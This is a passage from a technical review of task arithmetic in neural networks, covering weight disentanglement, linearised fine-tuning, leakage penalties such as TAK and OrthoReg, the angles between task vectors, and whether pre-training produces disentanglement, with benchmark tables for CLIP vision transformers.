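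In the two-weight toy network, linearising removes the term $c\,\theta_1\theta_2$, whose slope is zero at the starting weights, and leaves $\theta_1 a(x) + \theta_2 b(x)$. This reduces the disentanglement error from 1.20 to 0.20 when both coefficients are 1, but only from 0.03 to 0.02 when both are 0.1. Linearity is therefore most useful for large edits, where interaction causes most of the error, and it does not reduce leakage. It is not sufficient for task arithmetic, because linearised networks with random starting weights fail at it.

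The type of training can affect how much leaks. Sasaki and Sato applied the same condition to direct preference optimization, where the relevant gradient for each pair of responses is that of the better response minus that of the worse one. The two responses often share many words, whose contributions cancel, and more than 90% of the gradient's entries were close to zero. On two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the products of one task's vector with the other task's gradients were 11 to 35 times smaller than after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. These products measure leakage in the expansion, so they don't capture any interaction in the real network.

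### Localised eigenfunctions

The kernel also gives a condition under which linear fine-tuning leaks nothing. A kernel can be split into eigenfunctions $\phi_\rho$, which are fixed patterns over the inputs, each with a weight $\lambda_\rho$ called its eigenvalue:

$$k(x, x') = \sum_\rho \lambda_\rho\, \phi_\rho(x)\, \phi_\rho(x')$$

Every change that linear fine-tuning can make to the output is a combination of these patterns. If each task needs only patterns that are zero outside its own support, any combination of that task's patterns is also zero on the other tasks' inputs, so the task vectors can be added without interference. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proved that this localisation is sufficient for task arithmetic.

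To look for it in CLIP, they took 200 random training images from RESISC45, a dataset of aerial scenes, and 200 from Cars. They computed the kernel between the RESISC45 images and all 400 images for a ViT-B/32 trained on RESISC45. They then estimated the eigenfunctions using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions ranked by how much each contributes. The sum of the squared eigenfunctions at each image, which they call local energy, was much higher on the RESISC45 images than on the Cars images. Other pairs of datasets gave similar results.

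This fits the theory but does not fully confirm it, because the condition requires the energy on Cars to be zero, not just lower. Aerial scenes and photographs of cars also look very different. A randomly initialised network showed some concentration of energy too, though much less, so a difference in energy does not by itself show that a network can do task arithmetic.

Disentanglement does not always require localisation, as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues remark, because eigenfunctions that extend over several tasks can cancel on the tasks where no change is wanted. In the linearised toy network, suppose each task is a single input, with gradients $(1, 0.1)$ for task A and $(0.1, 1)$ for task B. The kernel is then 1.01 between a task and itself and 0.2 between the two tasks. Up to scale, one eigenfunction takes the values $(1, 1)$ on tasks A and B and the other takes $(1, -1)$, so neither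 is localised. Half their sum is 1 on task A and 0 on task B, and a task vector of about $(1.01, -0.10)$ produces this change.

Such cancellation is impossible if the eigenfunctions are linearly independent on each task's inputs, meaning that no combination of them vanishes there unless all its coefficients are zero. Localisation is then necessary. For data spread evenly around a ring, the eigenfunctions of untrained fully connected and convolutional networks are sine and cosine waves. These waves extend around the whole ring and are linearly independent on every arc, so such networks cannot do task arithmetic on tasks that occupy separate arcs.

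The toy network also shows why ordinary linear training doesn't find a solution that leaves task B unaffected. Training on task A alone moves the weights along task A's gradient, $(1, 0.1)$. The effect on task B is then $0.2/1.01$, or about 20%, of the effect on task A. A vector near $(1.01, -0.10)$ fits task A equally well without affecting task B, but nothing in task A's data favours it.

### Fine-tuning only the attention layers

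Tangent-space fine-tuning has practical drawbacks. A linearised network must compute a derivative alongside every operation, so it takes two to three times as long to process an input, and training needs about twice the memory. The edited model is also linearised, so it remains slow after training. *Model Merging* points out that the method must also be applied during fine-tuning, so it can't help with models that are already fine-tuned.

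*Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* proposes an alternative that needs less computation for transformers, the type of network used in CLIP's ViT models and in most language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which pass information between parts of the input, and layers that process each part separately. The method trains only the four weight matrices in each attention layer and freezes everything else. The network remains an ordinary one and needs no extra computation to run. In the post-hoc linearisation test, models trained this way lost less accuracy than fully fine-tuned models, which suggests they stayed closer to the linear region.

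On ViT-B/32, the eight-task sum reached 78.37%, compared with 76.26% for tangent-space fine-tuning and 70.00% for ordinary fine-tuning in the same experiments. On seven language tasks, the combined Flan-T5 model averaged 85.3%, compared with 77.8% for tangent-space fine-tuning and 73.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. Training the language model Flan-T5-base took about 10 minutes, compared with 41 minutes for the linearised version.

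The paper's ablation casts doubt on whether attention is the reason. Training the weights and biases of both kinds of layer gave 77.80% on ViT-B/32, about half a point less than training the attention weights alone, so most of the eight-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning must come from something else.

Attention-only fine-tuning also did less well in later reruns. In *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, it reached 78.2% on ViT-B/32 with the best coefficient but only 22.5% with a coefficient of 1, far below the unedited model. Tangent-space fine-tuning scored 78.8% with the best coefficient and 76.7% with a coefficient of 1. Attention-only fine-tuning's sensitivity to the coefficient suggests that a sum of eight vectors takes the network well outside the region where it is approximately linear. On six language tasks with T5-base,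 attention-only fine-tuning scored 72.9%, against 75.7% for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Penalising leakage without the other tasks' data

The method introduced in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement*, called TAK, keeps the linearised network and removes the leakage that linearity leaves behind. In a linearised network, the average squared leakage of a vector $\tau$ on task $t$ has a simple form:

$$\alpha^2\, \tau^\top G_t\, \tau, \qquad G_t = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_t|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_t} J(x)^\top J(x)$$

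Here $J(x)$ contains the gradients of all the network's outputs at $\theta_0$, and the sum runs over a sample of task $t$'s data. Adding this quantity to the training loss steers each task towards a vector that does not affect the other tasks, like $(1.01, -0.10)$ in the toy network. An earlier method by Yoshida and colleagues, τJp, computes the same kind of penalty from the other tasks' examples during training. TAK needs only the matrices $G_t$, so dataset owners can share these and keep their images private.

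$G_t$ is too large to use directly, because it has a row and a column for every weight in the network. TAK compresses it with Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), a method from optimisation theory. KFAC treats the layers as independent and replaces each layer's part of $G_t$ with a product of two small matrices. One summarises the activations that enter the layer, and the other summarises how strongly the network's output depends on the activations that leave it. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the full matrix would have about 348 billion entries, while the two small ones have about 590,000 each. TAK then merges the matrices of all the other tasks into one pair per layer, so the computing resources needed for the penalty do not grow with the number of tasks.

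Computing the matrices for all eight datasets takes about four minutes with 128 images per dataset. Training with the penalty uses a peak of 12.9 GB of memory, compared with 11.5 GB for plain tangent-space fine-tuning.

The penalty greatly improved tangent-space fine-tuning. With it, addition on ViT-B/32 reached 86.0% accuracy (97.8% normalised), compared with 78.8% (89.9% normalised) without it. A plain sum with a coefficient of 1 scored 85.8%, so the choice of coefficient hardly mattered. Negation reduced accuracy on the target tasks to 3.4%, compared with 9.3% without the penalty and 20.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. In a separate test that changed only the strength of the penalty, accuracy on addition rose from 75.2% with no penalty to 86.4% with a strong one, so leakage was evidently the main factor that limited the accuracy of the linearised models.

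The penalty does not recover the accuracy that linearised networks lose on single tasks. On the six language tasks, TAK reached a normalised accuracy of 98.9% but an absolute accuracy of only 78.7%, while ordinary specialists averaged 85.9%. TAK's approximation of $G_t$ can also fall short. τJp, which uses the other tasks' examples directly, scored 81.3% on the same language tasks. In a harder image test, each task was a group of classes from the same dataset, and the combined model had to choose among all the classes. τJp beat TAK by about six points on RESISC45 and five on EuroSAT, although TAK did slightly better on a third dataset.

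TAK as described so far needs no raw data from the other tasks, but it does need their matrices, so an engineer must know in advance which tasks will be combined. Replacing these matrices with a single set computed on ImageNet removes this requirement and still gave 84.7% on ViT-B/32. Liu, Qian and colleagues explain when such a substitute dataset $Q$ works. They look for numbers $a$ and $b$ such that every task vector satisfies

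$$\tau^\top G_t\, \tau \;\le\; a\, \tau^\top G_Q\, \tau + b\, \lVert\tau\rVert^2$$

If both numbers are small, a vector that is short and barely affects the substitute data cannot affect task $t$ much either. A good substitute is therefore sensitive to all the weight changes that matter for the other tasks. Across eight substitutes, ranging from the other tasks' own data to random noise, poorer coverage was associated with lower accuracy after addition (correlation −0.98). Without the two extreme cases, the correlation was −0.76, which is still strong but rests on only six substitutes.

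### Near-linear behaviour in an ordinary network

TAK's best results still come from a linearised network, which is slow to run. *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this slowdown with DELTA, a method that trains a linearised "teacher" and an ordinary "student" on the same task at the same time, then discards the teacher. As well as learning the task, the student learns to match the teacher's activations in the last hidden layer. At each step, DELTA multiplies both task vectors by the same random number between 0.5 and 1, so that the student also learns to match how the teacher responds to rescaling. Both networks are trained with a leakage penalty computed from general ImageNet images.

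Sommariva and colleagues compared the methods on ViT-B/32:

| Method | Addition, coefficient 1 (%) | Addition, best coefficient (%) | Normalised, best coefficient (%) | Left after negation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.0 | 73.5 | 80.4 | 20.4 |
| Attention-only fine-tuning | 22.5 | 78.2 | 86.3 | 16.7 |
| Tangent-space fine-tuning | 77.4 | 78.9 | 89.8 | 9.3 |
| τJp | 85.0 | 85.6 | 98.2 | 3.0 |
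| TAK | 86.0 | 86.1 | 97.8 | 2.8 |
| DELTA | 88.3 | 88.3 | 98.3 | 9.6 |

DELTA runs as fast as an ordinary network, but its training takes three times as long and uses twice the memory. Its lead in task addition comes partly from better single-task models, because the student can fit individual tasks more closely than its linearised teacher.

Sommariva and colleagues separated linearity from localisation by removing one part of DELTA at a time. Copying the teacher was the main cause of near-linear behaviour, which they measured by comparing the eight specialists' average activations with the activations of a network with their average weights. The leakage penalty was the main cause of localisation, keeping each specialist's activations close to the pre-trained model's on images from other tasks. Each part alone improved on ordinary fine-tuning, but the penalty alone came closer to the full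 method. For addition, confining each vector's effect to its own task therefore seems to matter more than making the network linear.

For negation, however, the two fully linearised methods with a leakage penalty cause far more forgetting than DELTA does. This may be because DELTA trains the student to copy the teacher only for positive coefficients, while negation uses negative ones.

For addition, engineers may not need to change fine-tuning. Cho and Jang's method, which works on models after ordinary fine-tuning, scored about a point below DELTA on ViT-B/32 and about a point and a half above it on ViT-L/14, where DELTA reached 92.7%. The experiments used different fine-tuned models, so small differences in score mean little. But the results show that much of the interference between ordinary task vectors can be removed after training, even though the networks that produced them were never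 linear.

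## Disentanglement compared with orthogonal weights and separate features

Near-linear behaviour helps task vectors combine but does not explain why one task's vector has so little effect on the network's outputs for another task's inputs. Researchers have suggested that the vectors point in unrelated directions, or that the tasks use separate features inside the network. Either could contribute to disentanglement, but is not equivalent to it.

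### Orthogonal task vectors

Two vectors are orthogonal when they meet at a right angle. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\tau_1, \tau_2) = \frac{\tau_1^\top \tau_2}{\lVert\tau_1\rVert\, \lVert\tau_2\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two task vectors equals 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they are opposite. Ilharco and colleagues found that the vectors of different tasks were mostly close to orthogonal, and suggested that this limits interference.

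A cosine compares two lists of weight changes without measuring their effect on the network's outputs, which is what disentanglement concerns. In a linearised network, disentanglement reduces to the no-leakage condition $\tau_j^\top J(x) = 0$ for every input $x$ from another task $t$, where $J(x)$ is the gradient at $\theta_0$. This condition does not include task $t$'s own vector. According to *CrossMean* (2026), Yoshida and colleagues proposed the same product as an indicator of interference and named their method τJp after it.

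The two-weight toy network shows that one condition can hold without the other. Its task vectors, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, are orthogonal, yet its disentanglement error is 1.20 when both coefficients are 1. In the linearised version, where the gradients are $(1, 0.1)$ for task A and $(0.1, 1)$ for task B, the task vectors that cause no leakage point along $(1, -0.1)$ and $(-0.1, 1)$. The angle between them is about 101°, so making them orthogonal would reintroduce leakage.

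The angle between task vectors is more informative when each vector points along its own task's gradients. Liu and colleagues show that after tangent-space fine-tuning, the dot product of two task vectors is a weighted sum of kernel values between the two tasks' training examples. If the kernel is close to zero across tasks, the vectors are nearly orthogonal. However, nearly orthogonal vectors do not imply a kernel close to zero, because the weights can be positive or negative and large kernel values can cancel.

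Random high-dimensional vectors are also nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.0001 for vectors with 100 million entries. A small cosine between task vectors can therefore be far above chance. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained two versions of the language model Qwen3-8B on easier and harder tasks in simulated apps. Their task vectors had cosines of 0.06 to 0.10. McClendon compared them with random updates of the same shape and concluded that this small shared component came from learning.

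### The argument from separate features

Liu and colleagues try to explain disentanglement by what happens inside each layer. A linear layer with input $h(x)$ and weight matrix $W$ computes one activation, $z_k = w_k^\top h(x)$, from each column $w_k$. They call each column a feature. A feature belongs to task $t$ if the network's output on task $t$'s inputs is sensitive to $z_k$.

Their first premise, task-feature specialisation, is that no feature belongs to two tasks. Cars and handwritten digits, for example, would rely on different columns of every layer. The second premise is that the network is linear in its weights near $\theta_0$, so that disentanglement reduces to $\tau_j^\top J(x) = 0$. One layer's contribution to this product is a sum over columns:

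$$\sum_k (\tau_j)_k^\top\, \nabla_{w_k} f(x; \theta_0), \qquad \nabla_{w_k} f(x; \theta_0) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k}\, h(x)$$

For an input $x$ from task $t$, every term has a zero factor. If column $k$ belongs to task $j$, it does not belong to task $t$, so $\partial f / \partial z_k$ is zero. If column $k$ does not belong to task $j$, training on task $j$ produced no gradient for it, so $(\tau_j)_k$ is zero. Every term is therefore zero, and the two tasks are disentangled.

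The second case also requires that a column irrelevant to task $j$ at $\theta_0$ stay irrelevant throughout fine-tuning, because otherwise training would start to change it. Liu and colleagues assume that the gradients are stable enough for this.

They also derive a geometric consequence called block-orthogonality, meaning that columns of $W$ belonging to different tasks are orthogonal. They first argue that features of different tasks must have uncorrelated activations. They then assume that the layer's inputs are whitened, so each entry has mean zero and variance one and is uncorrelated with the others. The covariance matrix of the activations then equals $W^\top W$, whose entries are the dot products of the columns, so uncorrelated activations imply orthogonal columns.

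### How well the premises hold

Liu and colleagues describe task-feature specialisation as an ideal that rarely holds in pre-trained models. Their theorem gives a sufficient condition, so even if it is correct, CLIP's task vectors may combine for another reason.

The linearity premise is also poorly supported. Experiments in 2023 had already found that post-hoc linearisation lowered the accuracy of CLIP's task vectors, and Hidekel and Raviv (2026) tested the premise more directly in *Watch Where You Linearize*. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on six tasks, then added one task's vector, with a coefficient of 0.2, to the model fine-tuned on another task. Across 30 ordered pairs, the average cosine between the actual change in outputs and the change predicted from the gradients at $\theta_0$ was 0.12. When the prediction used gradients at the fine-tuned model instead, the cosine was 0.95.

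The two predictions differ because of interaction between the task vectors. Gradients at $\theta_0$ account only for the leakage of the added vector, while gradients at the fine-tuned model also account for how the first task's vector has changed the network's response. Distance from $\theta_0$ does not explain the difference, since moving the same distance from the fine-tuned model in a random direction left the cosine at 0.945, while moving back along the model's own task vector made the prediction fail. During fine-tuning on SVHN and GTSRB, the response to other tasks' vectors turned by 45° within roughly the first 20 steps, which also counts against the assumption of stable gradients.

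The derivation of block-orthogonality also has gaps. To show that the features of different tasks are uncorrelated, Liu and colleagues treat a correlation between two activations as if changing one would change the other. But a layer computes its activations in parallel from the same input, so changing one doesn't change the others. Two columns could be identical, with later layers using one only for cars and the other only for digits. The features would then be specialised, but the angle between the columns would be 0°.

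It is also doubtful that the inputs to each layer are whitened. The normalisation in CLIP's transformers rescales the entries of each input but does not remove correlations between them. Some layers, such as the second feed-forward layer in each block, do not receive normalised inputs.

As evidence for their theory, Liu and colleagues measured the angles between columns of the weight matrices in a pre-trained CLIP ViT-B/16. In nearly all the matrices in its transformer blocks, the angles peaked sharply at 90°. The paper does not compare these angles with those between random columns, which would look much the same. The angle between two random columns averages 90°, with a standard deviation of about 2° for columns of 768 entries and about 1° for columns of 3,072.

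Their broader case is probabilistic. If specialisation always produces orthogonal columns, then observing such columns makes specialisation more likely:

$$P(\text{specialised} \mid \text{orthogonal}) = \frac{P(\text{specialised})}{P(\text{orthogonal})}$$

Near-orthogonal weight columns are evidence of specialisation, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often such columns would occur anyway. If the prior probability of specialisation is 10% and 95% of networks have near-orthogonal columns, observing them raises the probability to only 10.5%. The angles also do not show which columns belong to which task. Better evidence would be a grouping of columns by task, with angles closer to 90° between groups than within them, and closer than expected by chance.

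### OrthoReg

Because pre-trained networks rarely have fully separate features, Liu and colleagues try to shape the task vectors instead, using the fine-tuning penalty mentioned earlier. The method, called OrthoReg, minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_l \big\lVert (\Delta W^{(l)})^\top \Delta W^{(l)} - I \big\rVert_F^2$$

Here $\Delta W^{(l)}$ is the change to layer $l$'s weight matrix, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty uses no information from the other tasks, and it is zero when the columns of each update are orthogonal to one another and have length 1.

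Their proof that this reduces interference between tasks assumes that the gradients of individual examples point in nearly the same direction as their task's vector. This lets them replace the angle between $\tau_j$ and $J(x)$ with the angle between $\tau_j$ and $\tau_t$. The assumption is strong for classification, where examples with different labels push the same output in opposite directions.

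The proof next assumes that the updates for different tasks are independent random draws from all matrices with orthonormal columns. Two such draws are almost always nearly orthogonal, but this is true of independent random updates in general. The result therefore comes mostly from the assumption of independence. If two tasks received the same update with orthonormal columns, the penalty would be zero for both, even though the cosine between the updates would be 1.

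Liu and colleagues also argue that the penalty limits the size of the updates. For a layer with $d$ columns, it expands to

$$\lVert \Delta W^\top \Delta W \rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2 + d,$$

and when the update is small, the middle term dominates the change. The penalty therefore falls as the update grows. With 768 columns, an update needs a length of about 28 to bring it to zero. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*, found that the whole task vectors of two CLIP models, covering all layers, had lengths of only 1.8 to 3.2. A strong penalty would thus push ordinary updates to become larger.

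Despite these problems with the theory, OrthoReg improved most results. The table gives percentages for ViT-L/14 before and after adding the penalty. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and builds each update from two thin matrices.

| Fine-tuning method | Addition | Addition, normalised | Target accuracy left after negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.07 → 88.23 | 89.19 → 100.08 | 18.09 → 16.33 |
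| Tangent-space | 86.19 → 87.52 | 93.14 → 96.44 | 8.36 → 8.36 |
| Attention-only | 87.81 → 90.41 | 93.59 → 100.05 | 24.85 → 14.67 |
| LoRA on attention | 87.02 → 89.16 | 93.33 → 95.50 | 22.17 → 13.94 |

Liu and colleagues interpret normalised accuracy of about 100% to mean that there is almost no interference. As on ViT-B/32, part of the rise comes from weaker specialists, since the average accuracy of the ordinary specialists seems to have fallen from about 94% to 88%. The LoRA result is more convincing, because by the same estimate its specialists stayed at about 93% while the combined model gained two points.

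Heatmaps of cosine similarity show that the penalty also made task vectors more orthogonal. It is less clear whether this caused the gains, because the penalty also changes the size and shape of the updates. When LoRA trained only the feed-forward layers, the penalty had little effect, raising accuracy by 0.8 points on the two larger models and lowering it by 0.3 points on ViT-B/32.

Penalising leakage directly seems to work much better. On ViT-B/32, OrthoReg raised the accuracy of tangent-space fine-tuning from 74.68% to 76.35%, while TAK gained about seven points in its own experiments. But OrthoReg needs no information about other data and adds little training time. Fine-tuning ViT-L/14 on Cars took 177 minutes with it, compared with 158 without it and 281 for tangent-space fine-tuning.

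### Irrelevant, aligned and contradictory tasks

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, avoid the linearity premise. They prove when task arithmetic succeeds for a transformer with a single attention layer followed by a small feed-forward network, but only on very simple data. Each input is a set of tokens, which are unit vectors. A task has one pattern $\mu$, and the label depends on whether $\mu$ or $-\mu$ occurs more often among the tokens. The other tokens do not affect the label.

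The relation between two tasks is then a single number, $\rho = \mu_1^\top \mu_2$. The tasks are irrelevant to each other if $\rho = 0$, aligned if it is positive and contradictory if it is negative. For the edited model $\theta_0 + \tau_1 + \alpha\tau_2$, the theorems give these conditions, provided that $\alpha$ is not too large in either direction:

| Relation | Good at both tasks | Good at task 1, bad at task 2 |
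|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | $\alpha$ of about 1 or more | $\alpha$ zero or negative |
| Aligned | $\alpha$ of about $1 - \rho$ or more | Only if $\rho$ is well below 1, with $\alpha$ zero or slightly positive |
| Contradictory | No suitable $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ negative, within limits that depend on $\rho$ |

Fine-tuning in this model mainly strengthens the network's response to the task's own pattern. When the patterns are orthogonal, task 2's vector has a negligible effect on task 1's inputs. Orthogonality leads to disentanglement here because it is a property of the inputs and determines what each vector can affect.

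The guarantee for unlearning is limited because the theory starts from random weights, so the network can perform neither task at first. For irrelevant tasks, the condition includes $\alpha = 0$, which means not using task 2's vector at all. The theorem therefore shows that subtraction keeps task 2 unlearned without hurting task 1, but not that it removes an ability acquired in pre-training.

Li and colleagues checked the pattern on a small vision transformer that classified coloured handwritten digits as odd or even. In task 1, 95% of odd digits were red and 95% of even digits were green. In task 2, colour was uninformative (irrelevant), followed nearly the same rule (aligned) or followed the opposite rule (contradictory). They chose the best coefficient for each goal:

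| Relation | Goal | Best $\alpha$ | Task 1 accuracy (%) | Task 2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Both tasks | 1.4 | 91.83 | 88.40 |
| Irrelevant | Unlearn task 2 | −0.6 | 95.02 | 50.34 |
| Aligned | Both tasks | 0.2 | 95.62 | 92.46 |
| Aligned | Unlearn task 2 | 0.0 | 95.20 | 90.51 |
| Contradictory | Both tasks | 0.6 | 79.54 | 62.52 |
| Contradictory | Unlearn task 2 | −1.0 | 94.21 | 4.97 |

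The results match the theorems, but the 4.97% accuracy in the last row should not count as successful forgetting, because guessing would give 50%. A model that followed task 1's colour rule would get 5% of task 2's digits right, and reversing its answers would give 95%.

The aligned case matters most when removing knowledge, because related knowledge is often worth keeping. Li and colleagues trained the language model Phi-1.5 on two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a vector for the first Harry Potter book. The overlap between the model's text and the original fell by 37% for that book and almost as much, 35%, for the second Harry Potter book, compared with 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*.

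### What near-orthogonality guarantees

Zeng and colleagues derive limits on the harm from task arithmetic that apply to any network with a sufficiently smooth loss. They assume that each specialist has reached a minimum of its own loss $\mathcal{L}_i$, that every task vector has a squared length of at most $C$, and that the loss curves upwards around the specialist at a rate of at most $L_i$. They also assume that the coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1. If $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute cosine between any two task vectors, then addition and negation satisfy

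$$\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_{\text{add}}) - \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i) \le L_i C (1 + \epsilon), \qquad \mathcal{L}_j(\theta_0 - \alpha\tau_i) - \mathcal{L}_j(\theta_0) \le L_j C \left(\tfrac{3}{2} + \epsilon\right)$$

The second limit concerns a task $j$ that the edit should not affect. Lower cosines improve both limits, but neither limit is zero even when the vectors are orthogonal. In the proof for negation, the edited model differs from task $j$'s specialist by $\alpha\tau_i + \tau_j$, and when the vectors are orthogonal, Pythagoras' theorem gives this difference a squared length of at most $2C$. Because the loss is smooth, the edited model's loss is then at most $L_j C$ above the specialist's. Accounting for the gap between the specialist and the pre-trained model adds another $\tfrac{1}{2} L_j C$ to the limit.

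The calculation uses only the length of the edit and treats every direction as equally harmful, so it does not account for whether the edit affects task $j$'s inputs. The addition limit is also loose. By the same reasoning, the unedited model's loss is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} L_i C$ above the specialist's, which is a better guarantee than addition gets even with orthogonal vectors. The coefficients of 0.3 to 0.5 that worked well for eight CLIP tasks also break the assumption that they sum to 1, since they add up to between 2.4 and 4.

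Zeng and colleagues state that orthogonality does not guarantee good merging. In one experiment, they compressed eight task vectors for ViT-B/32 into four directions. Principal component analysis, which produces orthogonal directions, gave 53.2% accuracy after addition. Weighted averages of the task vectors, which need not be orthogonal, gave 68.9%. This case is rather artificial, because principal components can point away from the tasks they summarise.

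### Whether angles predict interference

Zeng and colleagues also tested cosine similarity on real task vectors of similar length. They added half of another task's vector to half of the MNIST vector and measured the loss on MNIST. Vectors more similar to the MNIST vector, such as those for house numbers and traffic signs, raised the loss more. But low similarity did not ensure a good combination. When they mixed vectors from two separately pre-trained CLIP models, average accuracy fell from about 71% to between 60% and 62%, even though the cosines between the two sets were very low.

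Hidekel and Raviv's larger comparison covered 30 pairs. With a coefficient of 0.4, the cosine between the task vectors barely predicted the loss of accuracy (correlation 0.12), while the forecast from gradients at the fine-tuned model predicted it much better (0.75). The forecast needs example inputs but no labels, and it also identified about three-quarters of the individual images whose predicted label changed.

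Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot show that task B's vector harms task A more than task A's vector harms task B. It also gives one number for a pair of vectors, whereas Zhu and colleagues find that interference in language models depends on the prompts.

McClendon notes that other experiments give conflicting results on how the cosine between task vectors relates to merging. In one, increasing the cosine while keeping each specialist's performance fixed made the merged model collapse. In another, cosine correlated only weakly with the benefit of merging, and vectors with a low overall cosine still shared many of their most important directions. These findings are compatible if strong alignment causes interference but differences among small cosines matter little. McClendon's own nearly orthogonal specialists don't resolve the question, because the merged models and each specialist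 alone all performed about as well as a jointly trained model, and 168 test tasks were too few to detect differences between them.

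## Whether pre-training produces disentanglement

If the angles between task vectors do not explain why the vectors combine, the reason may lie in the pre-trained network. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call weight disentanglement an emergent property of pre-training. This could mean that randomly initialized networks lack it, that many kinds of pre-training produce it, or that it grows gradually during pre-training. The evidence for these three claims differs a good deal.

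### Starting from random weights

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the eight-dataset addition benchmark with randomly initialized vision transformers. They kept the rest of the setup, including 2,000 training steps per dataset and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Untrained (%) | Specialists (%) | After addition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Ordinary | 5.3 | 48.5 | 5.5 |
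| ViT-B/32 | Tangent-space | 5.3 | 27.8 | 3.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | Ordinary | 4.8 | 40.6 | 4.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | Tangent-space | 4.8 | 24.7 | 4.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | Ordinary | 5.2 | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | Tangent-space | 5.2 | 24.8 | 6.1 |

Given the number of classes in each dataset, guessing would score about 4.7% on average. Addition therefore achieved nothing, although the ViT-B/32 specialists had clearly learned something about their tasks. The ViT-L/14 result is weaker evidence because its specialists had learned so little. The ViT-B/32 also had high disentanglement error for every pair of tasks that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues plotted.

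The comparison has a confound, because a randomly initialised network has much more to learn and training may therefore move its weights further. Long moves combine badly even in CLIP. Using the same training schedule does not remove this difference. The training algorithm, AdamW, moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, which adds up to about 0.01 over this schedule. The weights of an 86-million-weight network could therefore move a combined distance of about 90. Zeng and colleagues measured lengths of only 1.8 to 3.2 for CLIP's task vectors, so vectors from a random start could be many times longer. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues do not report how long those vectors were.

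Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, measured such distances for other image networks by training pairs on the same dataset, either from random weights or from weights pre-trained on ImageNet. On photographs, clip art and quick drawings, the pairs trained from scratch were 3.6 to 4.6 times as far apart as the fine-tuned pairs. On chest X-rays the ratio was only 1.3. Some of the distance between networks trained from scratch may predate training, because two sets of random weights are already far apart.

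A distance-matched control would compare task vectors of equal length. Shortening the vectors of the network trained from scratch would tell us little, since a barely trained network has no abilities to preserve. A better control would fine-tune CLIP until its weights had moved as far as that network's. If adding the task vectors still worked, pre-training must have changed how weight changes combine. If it failed, distance would be enough to explain the original result, and pre-training would matter only because it lets a network learn each task with small changes.

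Experiments with longer fine-tuning come fairly close to this control. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), simple averaging of specialist models with 4 billion weights gave 64.8% accuracy on mathematics when they had trained for a quarter of the usual time, but 20.3% when they had trained for five times as long. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) reports that long fine-tuning harms merging across several architectures and merging methods. Distance is therefore a serious candidate explanation, although longer training changes more than distance. Greater distance also doesn't make merging impossible. With TIES, which merges models by discarding small weight changes and resolving sign conflicts, accuracy on mathematics rose from 60.3% at a quarter of the usual training time to 66.7% at three times the usual.

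The tangent-space results in the table partly resolve the confound. Task vectors don't interact in a linearised network, so their length alone can't explain why addition failed there. Their directions must also have contributed, although the specialists were so weak that even modest leakage could have wiped out what they had learned.

It is less clear that the failure comes from interference between tasks. Neyshabur and colleagues also tested networks whose weights lie on the straight line between those of two trained networks. Accuracy held up between two fine-tuned networks but dropped sharply between two trained from scratch, even when both runs began from the same random weights. The networks in each pair had learned the same task, so interference between tasks could not have caused the drop. Weight changes from a random start seem to combine badly in general, and the failure of task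 addition may be one case of this.

Research on forgetting supports a benefit from pre-training more directly. These experiments train a network on task A, then on task B, and test it on A again. This is close to measuring disentanglement error on task A, except that the weight change for B starts from the weights already trained on A instead of from $\theta_0$. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found that large pre-trained networks forgot much less than networks trained from scratch, and that this advantage grew with the size of both the network and the pre-training dataset. *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (2021) made the comparison fairer by removing pre-training classes that overlapped with the later tasks. Pre-trained networks still forgot less, which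 the paper links to flatter regions of the loss, where a given change in the weights raises the loss less.

### After different kinds of pre-training

Hazimeh and colleagues asked whether networks without CLIP's text encoder, which they call closed-vocabulary models, are also disentangled. They trained the separate output layers by linear probing, which leaves the rest of the network frozen. Task addition then changes only the shared network.

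One study compared four kinds of pre-training. Supervised networks learned from ImageNet labels. MAE and DINO networks learned without labels, MAE by reconstructing hidden patches of images. For CLIP, the study used only the image encoder. The region of low disentanglement error around the pre-trained weights was largest for CLIP and smaller for MAE and DINO than for supervised networks. It was also clearly larger in a ViT-L/16 than in a ViT-B/16 with the same supervised pre-training, but increasing the number of labelled images from about 1 million to 14 million made little visible difference.

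Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had already found larger low-error regions in larger CLIP models. They also found such regions in a convolutional network, which has no attention layers, and in the language model T5 for one pair of tasks, film reviews and science questions. Low error between pairs of tasks is therefore common after pre-training.

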